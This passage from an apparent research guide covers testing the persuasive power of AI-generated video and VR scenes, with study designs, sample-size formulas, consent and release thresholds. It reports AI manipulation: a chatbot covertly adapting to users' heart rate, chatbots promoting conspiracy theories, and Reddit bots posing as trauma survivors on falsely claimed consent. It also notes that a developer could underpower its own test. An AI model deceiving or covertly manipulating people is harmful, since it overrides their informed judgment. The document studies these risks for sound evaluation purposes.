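Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar gap in an experiment on eating less meat for environmental reasons. The 64 participants watched 360-degree video in a headset or on a tablet. The headset group reported stronger intentions to cut down, but when the researchers offered snacks afterwards, participants in both groups tended to choose the one with meat. Most of the environmental behaviours that virtual reality has changed take little effort, such as recycling or using less water.

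### A forest fire in three media

A preregistered experiment at a university in the Netherlands shows that an intense experience can fail to change behaviour. All 277 participants read two magazine articles, one about actions against climate change and one about wildfires. One group only read the articles. A second group then watched four and a half minutes of a burning pine forest on a computer screen, and a third watched the same footage as 360-degree video in a headset.

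On a scale from 1 to 7, the sense of being in the forest averaged 5.05 in the headset, 4.48 on the screen and 2.22 after the articles alone. Negative emotions such as fear and worry averaged 5.15, 4.84 and 4.31, in the same order. Adding a film to the articles clearly increased negative emotion. The average was another 0.31 points higher in the headset than on the screen, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance with about 90 people per group.

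Participants then rated their plans to eat less meat and dairy, decided how much of a possible €30 prize to give to an environmental charity, and chose a vegan or ordinary chocolate bar that they believed was left over from another study. The three groups did not differ reliably on any of these measures. Average ratings of climate risk were above 6.25 out of 7 in every group, so participants had almost no room to become more concerned. To avoid the same problem, a test of the housing scene needs participants who don't already support the apartments.

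The researchers also found a chain of correlations. People who felt more present saw a greater risk and felt stronger emotions, and those people had weaker intentions to eat meat and dairy, as a climate campaign would want. For donations, the chain ran through perceived risk but not through emotion, and for the chocolate it didn't appear. The headset group planned and did much the same as everyone else, but someone who read only about these correlations could easily conclude that the headset had worked.

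In this experiment, the headset group rated the effects of climate change as further in the future than the article group did (5.01 against 4.51), although virtual reality is also supposed to make distant problems feel closer. The difference may be due to chance, or fear may have led viewers to distance themselves from the threat.

### Presence as an explanation

Pooled evidence supports the claim that virtual reality increases presence, the feeling of being inside the scene. Most researchers who find an effect of virtual reality attribute it to presence, but the pooled evidence does not support the claim that presence increases persuasion. Ma and colleagues found that more immersive settings had a large effect on presence but a small one on persuasion. The effect on narrative transportation was not significant, though only four studies had measured it. In the health experiments that Lee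 and colleagues pooled, spatial presence had no direct influence on persuasion.

Proving that presence changes attitudes is as hard as proving that absorption in a story does. Headsets add a complication, because people who enjoy gadgets may both report a stronger sense of presence and rate the proposal higher.

A better test varies presence and keeps the message the same. Researchers could narrow the field of view for half the headset group, or stop the picture from following small head movements (though this might make people ill). Nikolaou used a cleverer method to study social presence, the feeling of being there with someone else. Software removed the people from a 360-degree film and left the place unchanged. A developer with a video generator could do this cheaply. One version would show the nurse in the kitchen and the other would show the kitchen empty, with the same voice explaining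 the rent in both. If both versions changed support by the same amount, seeing the nurse would have added little.

### Fear, hope and the choice of medium

The message that works best in one medium may not work best in another. *Virtual reality better than video for evoking fear, spurring climate action* (Tutella, 2024) describes an experiment by Mengqi Liao and colleagues at Penn State with 130 online participants. Half saw a healthy coral reef decline, with a warning about the consequences of inaction. The other half saw mostly damaged coral, with a message about what climate policies could achieve. The warning led to more support for environmental policies when people could explore the reef, and the hopeful message led to more when they watched a recorded video of it.

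The "virtual reality" in that experiment was a scene that participants explored on an ordinary computer, without a headset. This makes the result more relevant to a world model such as Genie 4 than to a 360-degree film. Each of the four groups had only about 30 people, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. S. Shyam Sundar, the senior author, suggests that moving around leaves people less able to think through possible gains.

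For the housing scene, a developer could generate one street that nurses are leaving because of the rent and another where nurses have moved into new apartments. A developer who tested only the hopeful street, on only one device, could find a small effect and be wrongly reassured about a model that is much more persuasive when it frightens people.

### Living in someone else's body

A headset that tracks movement can give the wearer a virtual body. When she raises her arm, the virtual arm rises, and after a few minutes many people start to feel that the virtual body is their own. Psychologists call this feeling embodiment, and flat film has no equivalent.

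In 2013, Tabitha Peck and colleagues gave 60 light-skinned women different virtual experiences, in which some had a dark-skinned body that moved with them. Those women showed less implicit racial bias afterwards than the other groups on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. In 2016, a team led by Domna Banakou found a reduction in bias that lasted at least a week after the last session.

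Changing what happens to the virtual body can reverse the result. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one study in which White participants went through a job interview in a Black body, and another in which they faced a hostile crowd. Implicit bias increased in both. In a third study, a shooting exercise, implicit bias scores fell more for participants given White virtual bodies than for those given Black ones. The researcher running the sessions was Black, and participants may have been trying not to appear prejudiced.

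Across nine samples with 411 people, taking the perspective of someone in another social group improved attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than taking the perspective of someone in one's own (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). That is a large effect, but the researchers left out two samples with unusual results, one of them from a study in which having a female virtual body increased gender bias. Most of the studies used the Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times, and a change in reaction times can't be converted into points of support for a policy. Canet and Marin-Garcia found that the effect on openly stated attitudes was smaller, at 0.30, and not statistically reliable.

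Some embodiment findings have weakened when the same team ran further experiments. Sun Joo Ahn and colleagues put 49 students in the virtual body of a cow, and these students felt closer to nature than students who watched a video. A second experiment, with 53 participants, used the body of a coral and found a weaker difference that faded over time. The third and largest, with 126 participants, also used the coral and found no difference. The animal changed as well as the sample, so these aren't clean replications, but the results are a good reason not to base a release decision on one small headset study.

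Nikolaou and colleagues also found that embodiment made no difference to the headset's average advantage over other media. A plain 360-degree film may be about as persuasive as a scene that gives the viewer a tracked body, and it is much easier to generate.

Simulating an experience can also worsen attitudes toward the people who live with it. In a study of 112 people, a virtual simulation of schizophrenia alone made participants want more distance from people with the condition, while the simulation combined with a written empathy exercise improved their attitudes. A designer can find such a problem in a pilot and rewrite the scene, but a world model that generates events as the user goes along could put the user's virtual body in front of a hostile crowd without anyone having planned it. Testers should therefore check whether attitudes worsen as well as whether they improve.

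### When an AI speaks inside the headset

The closest experiment to an AI persuader in virtual reality is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wore a headset and talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions on subjects such as social media and the cost of living. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes in a plain virtual room with no visible character.

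In half of the conversations, the model received the participant's heart rate and pupil size from sensors in the headset, along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone to match, without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

With the sensors on, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot on a 7-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), or about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale (1 to 18). Participants moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it. While the sensing was secret, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive. After disclosure, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear change in the extra attitude shift. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain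 the lower ratings.

When the researchers turned sensing off, they removed the instructions along with the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. An earlier check suggests that the data did contribute. Judges saw emotional adaptation in almost all replies when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. This doesn't show that the model identified anyone's feelings correctly. It asked fewer questions with sensing on, and a more assertive style might have been enough to shift opinions. Giving the model another person's heart rate would help test this. If opinions moved just as far, accurate sensing would not be the cause.

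Wei and colleagues had no flat-screen group, so their result is about sensing, not virtual reality. The result still matters for headsets because some already have these sensors. If a product will use their data after release, the test has to use it too.

Other experiments have tested embodied AI characters. Kroczek (2024), in *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions*, had 46 people talk in virtual reality with a character controlled by a language model. Participants found an extraverted character more likeable and realistic than an introverted one. Lim (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, tested an AI health coach whose gender did or didn't match the participant's. People felt more present with the coach than with a text-only agent, but matching gender did not significantly affect whether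 they chose a healthy snack. Liking and presence seem fairly easy to raise in these conversations, but changes in behavior are harder to detect.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that waits of more than four seconds made conversations in virtual reality worse, and that fillers such as a gesture or a short remark made the wait seem shorter. A slow server during the test could therefore make the talking nurse look less persuasive than she will be after release. Researchers should log all delays and keep them similar across conditions.

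Generated scenery raises problems that the older studies didn't have. If a door changes shape when the viewer looks away, or her two eyes receive slightly inconsistent pictures, she is inside the faulty scene, which may make her ill as well as sceptical. As with films, a test of the generator needs many different settings and characters.

### A protocol for the nurse's kitchen

A headset test needs two messages and two devices. Some participants see the housing scene in a headset and some see it on a flat screen. Two more groups see a garden on the same devices. The numbers in this example are invented:

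| Rise in support for the apartments | Housing scene | Garden scene | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat screen | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The scene's treatment effect is 6 points in the headset and 5 on the screen, so the headset adds 1 point to the message's effect. Comparing only the two housing groups would give a difference of 2 points, but 1 of those comes from wearing a headset at all, perhaps because it puts people in a good mood and they give kinder ratings. Many published studies have no neutral headset group, so they can't separate these two effects.

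The session could run as follows:

1. A few days beforehand, participants rate the apartment proposal online among several other local issues, so that it doesn't stand out. They also report how often they have used virtual reality and whether they get motion sick.
2. At the laboratory, everyone spends five to ten minutes in a neutral virtual place, including people who will later use the flat screen. This absorbs some of the novelty. Anyone who feels ill can leave now, before random assignment, so that sickness doesn't remove people from only one group.
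3. After a short break, software assigns each person to a message and a device. The length, sound and script are the same on both devices.
4. Participants rate the proposal, and then answer questions about presence and about symptoms such as nausea and eye strain.
5. Before they leave, all groups get the same offer to sign a real petition or give away part of their payment.
6. Some weeks later, participants rate the proposal again online, away from the equipment and the staff.

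One neutral session won't remove all the novelty for someone new to headsets. Researchers can check how much remains by comparing people who own a headset with those who don't, or by inviting some participants back for a second scene on another day. If the headset's advantage disappears on the second visit, the advantage probably came from novelty.

The flat version needs careful design because of the difference between 0.53 and 0.28. Most people on social media will see a fixed frame chosen by an editor, which makes sure that they look at the nurse. A picture that participants can turn with a mouse better isolates the headset's effect. Researchers can also record what each headset viewer looked at and show that recording to someone in the flat-screen group, so that both see the same things in the same order. Head movements are worth recording anyway, since they can show whether a viewer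 looked away and missed part of the message.

Sickness from the headset can bias the result in either direction. A nauseous viewer may stop listening, or may judge the proposal more harshly because she feels ill. Nikolaou and colleagues found no clear link between sickness and attitudes in the studies they reviewed, but some of those studies had excluded people who felt ill. As in a film test, the main analysis should include people who stopped early. Headset sessions in the reviewed studies averaged seven minutes, and an hour in a generated world could have quite different effects.

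Taking off the headset to fill in a form breaks the experience, so some researchers ask their questions while participants are still wearing it. R-AIMS's *Virtual Agents as Research Tools* describes a 2026 study with 36 participants in which a virtual character driven by a language model read out the questionnaire. This could work well for questions about presence and sickness, but it seems a poor way to ask about the apartments. People might soften their answers for a friendly character, especially one that resembles the nurse, so a silent slider is safer for that question.

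Researchers can also observe behaviour directly. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a virtual dog, cat and horse appeared in the participant's real surroundings through a headset. The animals tried to get people to dispose of rubbish, feed them or stop using their phones, so the researchers could observe whether anyone did. For the housing scene, participants should receive the petition on paper or on their own phone after removing the headset, because signing it inside the virtual kitchen might feel like part of the story.

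## Sample size, follow-up and protection of participants

A laboratory that runs the headset protocol with 100 people per group could easily miss the roughly 5 points that headsets added on average in the studies Nikolaou pooled. Before recruiting anyone, a developer can calculate the smallest effect a test is likely to detect, how many films it needs, and what an estimated effect of only 1 point would allow the developer to conclude.

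### How many viewers

Suppose one group watches the housing film and an equally large group watches the gardening film. The number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) / δ²

All the inputs are assumptions or choices:

- σ, the standard deviation of the ratings, is 25 points.
- ρ, the correlation between people's ratings before and after, is 0.8.
- δ, the smallest effect that the test should detect reliably, is 2 points.
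- The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the film has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points.

The test needs about 883 viewers per group. Without the baseline rating, the term (1 − ρ²) drops out of the formula and the test needs about 2,450 per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point instead of 2 quadruples the required sample.

With 100 people per group, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 5.9 points. The headset protocol has four groups because it subtracts the effect of simply wearing a headset, and this extra subtraction adds chance error. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the headset's remaining effect would have to be at least about 8.4 points to be reliably detected.

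Published data give some idea of whether the inputs are realistic. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The reported effects imply that initial ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points, but the researchers admitted only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. A developer could reduce σ in the same way, but would then learn nothing about people with firm views.

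The assumed correlation may be too high. With σ at 25 and ρ at 0.8, adjusting for the baseline leaves a standard deviation of 15 points. In the debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the confidence interval for coached debaters against the slowed-down AI implies a standard deviation closer to 20. This is a rough check, since many participants had several conversations and the interval also reflects differences between persuaders. If 20 is right, the film test needs about 1,570 viewers per group.

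Asking for a rating beforehand might also change how people respond to the film. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared survey designs across six studies and found that taking a baseline rating greatly improved precision with little or no bias. Because their participants were mostly practised survey-takers, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six classic experiments in three American samples totalling 13,163 people. They also recommend the baseline rating for most purposes, but found that it slightly weakened treatment effects. A developer who hopes to show that a film has little influence should mention this, because the error favours that conclusion.

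*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected precision also assumes that the extra questions don't make participants drop out. Under the assumptions here, including a baseline rating would still give an estimate at least as precise as leaving it out, even if it made half the sample drop out, but the people who stayed might be unusually patient.

### How many films

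The 883 viewers are enough to measure the effect of one particular film. A result about the generator also has to allow for the variation between films, so its standard error has two parts:

standard error = √(2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + τ²/k)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true effects between films, and k is the number of films, with each viewer watching one. The formula leaves out any differences between gardening films. If τ is 3 points, the standard error with 883 viewers per group is about 3.1 points with one film and 0.98 with 20.

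With fewer than 18 films, the test could not reliably detect an average effect of 2 points, however many viewers took part. It needs about 7,500 viewers per group with 20 films, about 1,370 with 50, and about 1,070 with 100. Generating a film costs far less than recruiting thousands of people, so the developer should usually make more films.

A τ of 3 is a cautious guess. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects an analysis of human-made American campaign advertisements, gives standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in three sets of elections. Those advertisements had small effects on vote choice, and the standard deviation was roughly half the average effect. For generated films that move viewers by 5 points on average, the same proportion would make τ about 2.5. A developer with 20 or more films can estimate τ from the results, but a developer with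 a single film has to borrow a figure from elsewhere.

### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose the test with 20 films produces an estimate of 1 point, with a standard error of 0.98. The result is not statistically significant, which means only that the data are compatible with an effect of zero. They are equally compatible with an effect of 2 points, since 0 and 2 are the same distance from the estimate. A press release claiming that the films had no effect would therefore be unjustified.

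An upper bound is more informative. For a one-sided 95% bound, researchers add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. If they repeated the whole test many times, the bound would lie above the true average effect in 95% of the tests.

| Films | Viewers per group | Standard error | Upper bound if the estimate is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 883 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 883 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
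| 20 | 883 | 0.98 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 883 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

(With only a handful of films, the multiplier should be somewhat larger than 1.645, so the bounds for 5 and 20 films are slightly too low.)

If the developer had promised in advance to call an effect small only when the bound was below 3 points, the test with 20 films would pass and the test with one film would fail. Researchers who forget the variation between films would calculate a bound of 2.2 points for the one-film test and wrongly pass it.

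Judging a model by the upper bound on its effect also removes the incentive to recruit too few people. A small sample makes a non-significant result easier to get, but it raises the upper bound. Even 883 viewers per group may be too few. If the true effect is 1 point, a test with 20 films and 883 viewers per group has only about a 65% chance of producing an upper bound below 3 points. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,290 viewers per group with 20 films, or about 960 with 50 films.

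Costello and colleagues report their null results in a similar way. They found no significant difference between how far the chatbot raised belief in a conspiracy theory and how far it lowered it. The estimated difference was 1.5 points (confidence interval −0.95 to 4.0), so they claim only to rule out differences larger than 4 points.

### The plan and the subgroups

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data. For a film test, the plan should specify the main outcome, the number of films and viewers, the rules for excluding people, and the largest effect that will count as small. Registries let researchers keep a plan private for a time, so a developer can file one without revealing an unreleased model.

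Unlike academic researchers, who are usually tempted to find an effect, a developer may prefer to find none. It can get that result by using dull films, inattentive viewers or an unusually persuasive comparison. The developer should therefore also state in the plan how it will check that participants watched.

It helps to report when plans change. Hackenburg and colleagues state that they used no power calculation and recruited as many people as they could, aiming for about 1,000 conversations in each condition with human persuaders. They also state that they hadn't preregistered their follow-up. Costello and colleagues label one of their four studies exploratory for the same reason.

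Subgroup analyses need particular care because each extra test adds a chance of a false finding. If a developer tests whether the film's effect varies with 14 characteristics, and none of them matters, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁴, if the tests are independent). Hackenburg and colleagues specified 14 such characteristics in advance and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The AI's advantage over human persuaders varied reliably with only two, people's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue.

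The opposite mistake is to conclude that subgroups don't differ when the test was too small to detect a difference. If half the sample is under 50 and half is over, the developer needs four times as many viewers, about 3,500 per group, to detect a 2-point difference in the film's effect between them as to detect a 2-point average effect.

An average can also hide a susceptible minority that no questionnaire identifies. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot moved belief by an average of 13.6 points when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 12.1 when it argued against one. Yet 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side when it promoted the theory, compared with 16% when it argued against it. A film test should report the share of viewers who moved a long way, minus the share of the gardening group who moved as far, because some people's answers change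 a lot between surveys even when nothing has persuaded them.

### Participants who guess the purpose

If viewers guess what the film is for and adjust their answers to be helpful, the treatment effect will be too large.

The evidence from chatbots is fairly reassuring that participants aren't just changing their answers to please researchers. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, and when they measured belief differently. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief but had little effect on what participants would post about it. They argue, indirectly, that people who were just being helpful should have changed both answers. That is reasonable, but posting puts a person's reputation at risk, so participants might report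 more belief to please a researcher and still refuse to post.

Telling participants about the aim did make the chatbot less persuasive in the British disclosure test described earlier, so a developer shouldn't assume that disclosure never matters. In a pilot, the developer could tell a random half of the viewers that the film is meant to persuade them. If the effect is about the same in both halves, the developer has little reason to conceal the aim in the main test, and disclosing it makes consent simpler. If the effect differs, the developer can hide the apartment question among others, as in the headset protocol, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Removing those who guessed correctly would be a mistake, because the housing film gives viewers more clues than the gardening film does.

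### Follow-up

The developer can't tell from same-day ratings whether an effect will last an hour or until the next election. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of a chatbot conversation remained after a month. If a 5-point effect from a film faded at the same rate, 2 points would remain, and detecting them would take 883 people per group at follow-up. If 70% of participants return, the developer has to start with about 1,260 per group. The correlation between baseline and follow-up ratings will probably have weakened by then too. If it is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the starting number rises to nearly 1,800 per group.

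Following up with participants after a week or two and again after two months would show whether the effect is still fading. The second follow-up matters because the advantage of stories over other messages has sometimes lasted that long.

Dropout does not bias the comparison if it is unrelated to the film. But suppose 75% of the gardening group returns and only 70% of the housing group, perhaps because the film annoyed some of its opponents. Lee bounds show how much this gap could change the result. Researchers remove the surplus from the gardening group, 44 of 662 people, and calculate the effect twice, once without the 44 highest ratings and once without the 44 lowest. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the two results lie about 2 points above and below the original estimate. An estimated effect of 2 points could then be anything from 0 to 4, before allowing for chance.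 The method assumes that the film did not make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

In the debater study, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before giving a final rating, and the dropout rate differed between conditions in two of the four experiments. Lee bounds on the AI's advantage over the human persuaders stayed above zero.

Researchers also learn little from a single viewing about how seeing such films every week affects a person. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, repeated stealth persuasion had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for one overt conversation. The smaller effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is about 0.85 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. A test with 883 people per group would detect this effect only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need almost 4,900.

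To test whether the effects of films accumulate, a developer could randomly assign people to watch one, three or ten films about housing over a month, with gardening films bringing everyone's total to ten. The housing films should all be different, because if people rewatched the same one, the test would measure boredom with it as much as the effect of repeated exposure.

### Consent when the aim is hidden

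Participants can agree to a study without knowing its exact hypothesis, as long as they know what might happen to them. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. For the housing film, researchers could tell participants in the form that they will watch a short video on a local subject, that some of it may be invented, and that they will be told the full purpose afterwards.

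The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no workable alternative, and it forbids deception about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and allow participants to withdraw their data.

Someone other than the product team should decide whether a test meets such standards. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an internal review board at Google DeepMind chaired by independent academics. An outside board would be more independent, which matters especially when a launch date depends on the result.

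The test could also affect people who don't take part. If the developer recruits residents of a city about to vote on a real apartment proposal, the test could affect the vote. Recruiting elsewhere avoids this. The results are also sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements but withheld most of the transcripts, partly because conversations labelled by how far they changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. A library of films ranked by effect carries the same risk.

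### Headsets and minors

A headset surrounds the viewer with the scene, so she can't look away from something frightening as she could on a laptop. Before the session, staff should show her how to take the headset off and agree on a word that stops the session. They should also describe any distressing content in general terms and tell her that she will be paid in full even if she stops early. If a world model generates the scene live, nobody can check it beforehand, so a staff member needs to watch it throughout and be able to end it.

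Participants who stop the scene can stay in the study. Staff can ask them, without pressure, whether they would still answer the final questions, which also reduces dropout. If the headset records eye movements or heart rate, staff should tell participants before they put it on.

Whether to include minors is a separate decision. Usually a parent must give permission and the child must also agree, and a child's refusal is final. Results from adults can't replace a test with minors. In the studies by Costello and colleagues, average ages ranged from the mid-forties to 59. Age didn't reliably predict how far people's views moved, but the samples included no children. It seems sensible to test adults first, and to show teenagers only films that caused adults no lasting distress and contain no false claims about the real world. The most worrying material would then remain untested on the youngest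 viewers, and a developer could restrict their access to it instead.

### Whether a debrief undoes the shift

Costello and colleagues tested whether a debrief returns participants to where they started, as researchers often assume. After a chatbot had argued participants into a conspiracy theory, they read that they had probably seen false claims, then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief had risen by 13.6 points and the debrief lowered it by 19.2, leaving participants about 6 points below their starting level. In the second study, they ended about 3 points below it.

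Overshooting is welcome when a debrief corrects a false conspiracy theory, but reasonable people disagree about a zoning proposal, so leaving participants 6 points more hostile to apartments would be a new problem. A third rating after the debrief would reveal it. That rating could be biased, because people who have just learned they were misled may want to show that they no longer believe what they were told. It also wouldn't measure whether the correction lasts. A page of text after a film may correct much less than a personal conversation did.

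The corrections needed in the debrief depend on the film. Researchers should explain that the nurse doesn't exist and, if the rent figure is accurate, say so.

If researchers debrief participants immediately, ratings a month later will reflect both the film and its correction. Researchers could wait until after the last follow-up, but participants would then spend weeks believing that an invented character, such as a nurse, was real, and those who drop out might never read the explanation. Delay is easier to defend when all the film's factual claims are true. If the film contains a false statistic or a fabricated event, participants should get the correction before they leave, even though the developer then can't measure how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted.

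### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion in ordinary life by having bots post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots posted 1,783 comments over four months without users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported in April 2025 that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a separate model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could exploit those details.

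The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The secret experiment on Reddit went ahead despite ethical review. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported the university's statement that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The committee later gave the project's leader a formal warning, though it judged the risks to be minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers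 decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before any similar study.

The researchers argued that the social importance of the question justified breaking the forum's rules. The question does matter, since undisclosed bots are a realistic threat, and paid survey participants, unlike the forum's users, know that they are in a study. A member of the team also checked each comment for harmful content. But none of the users could refuse, stop or withdraw their data, and nobody could debrief people who read a comment without replying, because they left no trace. Anyone who confided in the supposed survivor was also deceived about who they were confiding in.

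Posting the housing film in a real neighbourhood group, with the nurse presented as a local resident, would repeat most of these wrongs. The imitation feed described earlier lets people scroll past the film after they agree to take part. For a longer test, volunteers could install a browser extension that places films in their own social media feeds for several weeks. They would know that some posts belonged to a study, but not which ones.

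## Deciding what a result means for release

Suppose a developer tests 50 generated housing films and finds that they shifted viewers' attitudes 5 points more than the gardening films did. Nobody has agreed what should happen next, because no regulator has set a limit in points and Google DeepMind describes its threshold for manipulation only in words. The developer has to choose its own limit, preferably before it sees the result.

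### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest rule caps the size of the attitude shift, for instance at 4 points. But professional video advertisements typically shift opinions on policy by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, so this cap would hold a video model to a stricter standard than an advertising agency. The result also depends on the topics tested. The same model could pass with films about abortion, on which most people made up their minds long ago, and fail with films about a local drainage scheme.

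Another rule limits how much more persuasive the model's films may be than professional human-made ones. Two studies of text chatbots suggest how quickly that comparison can change. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as human-made videos. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models a few months later, the chatbots beat a human video by about 7 percentage points on one of the same issues. Under a rule allowing a 5-point lead, the older models would have passed and the newer ones would have failed. However, the typical chatbot also wrote 614 words per conversation in the later study, up from 281, and followed different instructions, so these differences may explain part of the jump.

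The choice of human film also affects how persuasive a model appears. One of the 2025 experiments used a three-minute clip of a teacher because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. A strong comparison like this makes a model look less persuasive than a random sample of advertisements would.

A developer can also compare the new model with its previous one. This takes the least work because the old films already exist. Any tendency to please the researchers should also affect both sets of viewers about equally. However, small increases can add up over several releases. If each release moves viewers 1.5 points further than the last and the limit is 2, every release passes, but after four releases the films move viewers 6 points further than the original ones did. Comparing each release with one permanent set of old films would reveal this.

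The table applies all three rules to one set of invented results, in which the new model's films shift viewers' attitudes by 5 points, professional films by 4.5 and the previous model's films by 3.5.

| Rule | Result | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 4 points | Fails | Ordinary advertising may do as much |
| No more than 2 points above professional films | Passes, at 0.5 | A campaign can afford far more generated films |
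| No more than 2 points above the previous model | Passes, at 1.5 | Small increases add up, and the previous model may already have been a problem |

Comparing AI-generated films with professional ones seems the fairest test for attitudes, using the permanent reference set to check for drift. An absolute cap makes more sense for belief in invented events and for lasting distress, because a skilled human forger's ability to deceive people doesn't make it acceptable for a model to do so. In each case, the developer should compare the upper bound on the effect with the limit.

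### Extreme effects and vulnerable viewers

All three rules use averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a frightening film causes lasting panic in one viewer in 2,000. A test with 883 viewers has only about a 36% chance of including at least one such person. If two million people then watch the film, about 1,000 will suffer lasting panic. No affordable test before release can rule out harm this rare, so the developer also needs a way for viewers to report it afterwards.

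Researchers can plan for more common differences in how easily people are persuaded. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research suggesting that people who understand AI models better are less susceptible to them. A sample of experienced online survey-takers may therefore understate the effect on people who rarely use AI.

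A developer could set a separate limit for groups it has reason to worry about, such as older people with little experience of AI, and recruit enough of them to test it.

### Whether true information should count

A film may change minds by telling people something true. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to show them, with true evidence, that an action is in their interest. If so, a capable model could be extremely persuasive without manipulating anyone. A cap on the total shift in attitudes would penalise such a model, and its developer could meet the cap by making the films less informative.

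False information also persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Costello and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot as more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic scenario in which rival campaigns race to find, distort or invent facts.

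A developer can separate the effect of accurate claims from that of false ones by making each film twice, once with only fact-checked claims and once without that restriction. If the fact-checked films move viewers by 4 points and the unrestricted ones by 5, false or invented material adds 1 point, which should count against the model. In a similar test with text, Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, and it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

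The developer should still publish the 4-point shift. A film can mislead with true statements, for example by saying that rents rose but leaving out a nearby town where new apartments didn't slow the increase. I would not stop a release over such a shift, because human campaigners select their facts too.

### From a shift to a number of people

A treatment effect describes the people who watched. To estimate a film's wider influence, a developer can multiply four quantities:

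people offered the film × share who watch × share whose position changes × share still changed later

For the housing film, the assumptions are:

- 100,000 residents have the film in their social media feeds.
- 30% of them watch it, as in the earlier feed example.
- 8% of viewers switch to supporting the proposal, after subtracting any who switch the other way. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point rise takes about this share across the midpoint.
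- Half of the switches remain after a month.

Studies of human-made video give the last assumption some support. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 56% of the teacher video's average effect remained after five weeks. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed Americans news clips about breaking up large technology companies. A week later, 47% of the effect remained for a clip from the liberal channel MSNBC and 37% for one from the conservative channel Fox News, though the remaining Fox effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

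| | Everyone has to watch | The film plays in a feed | People have to open a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offered the film | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who watch | 100% | 30% | 2% |
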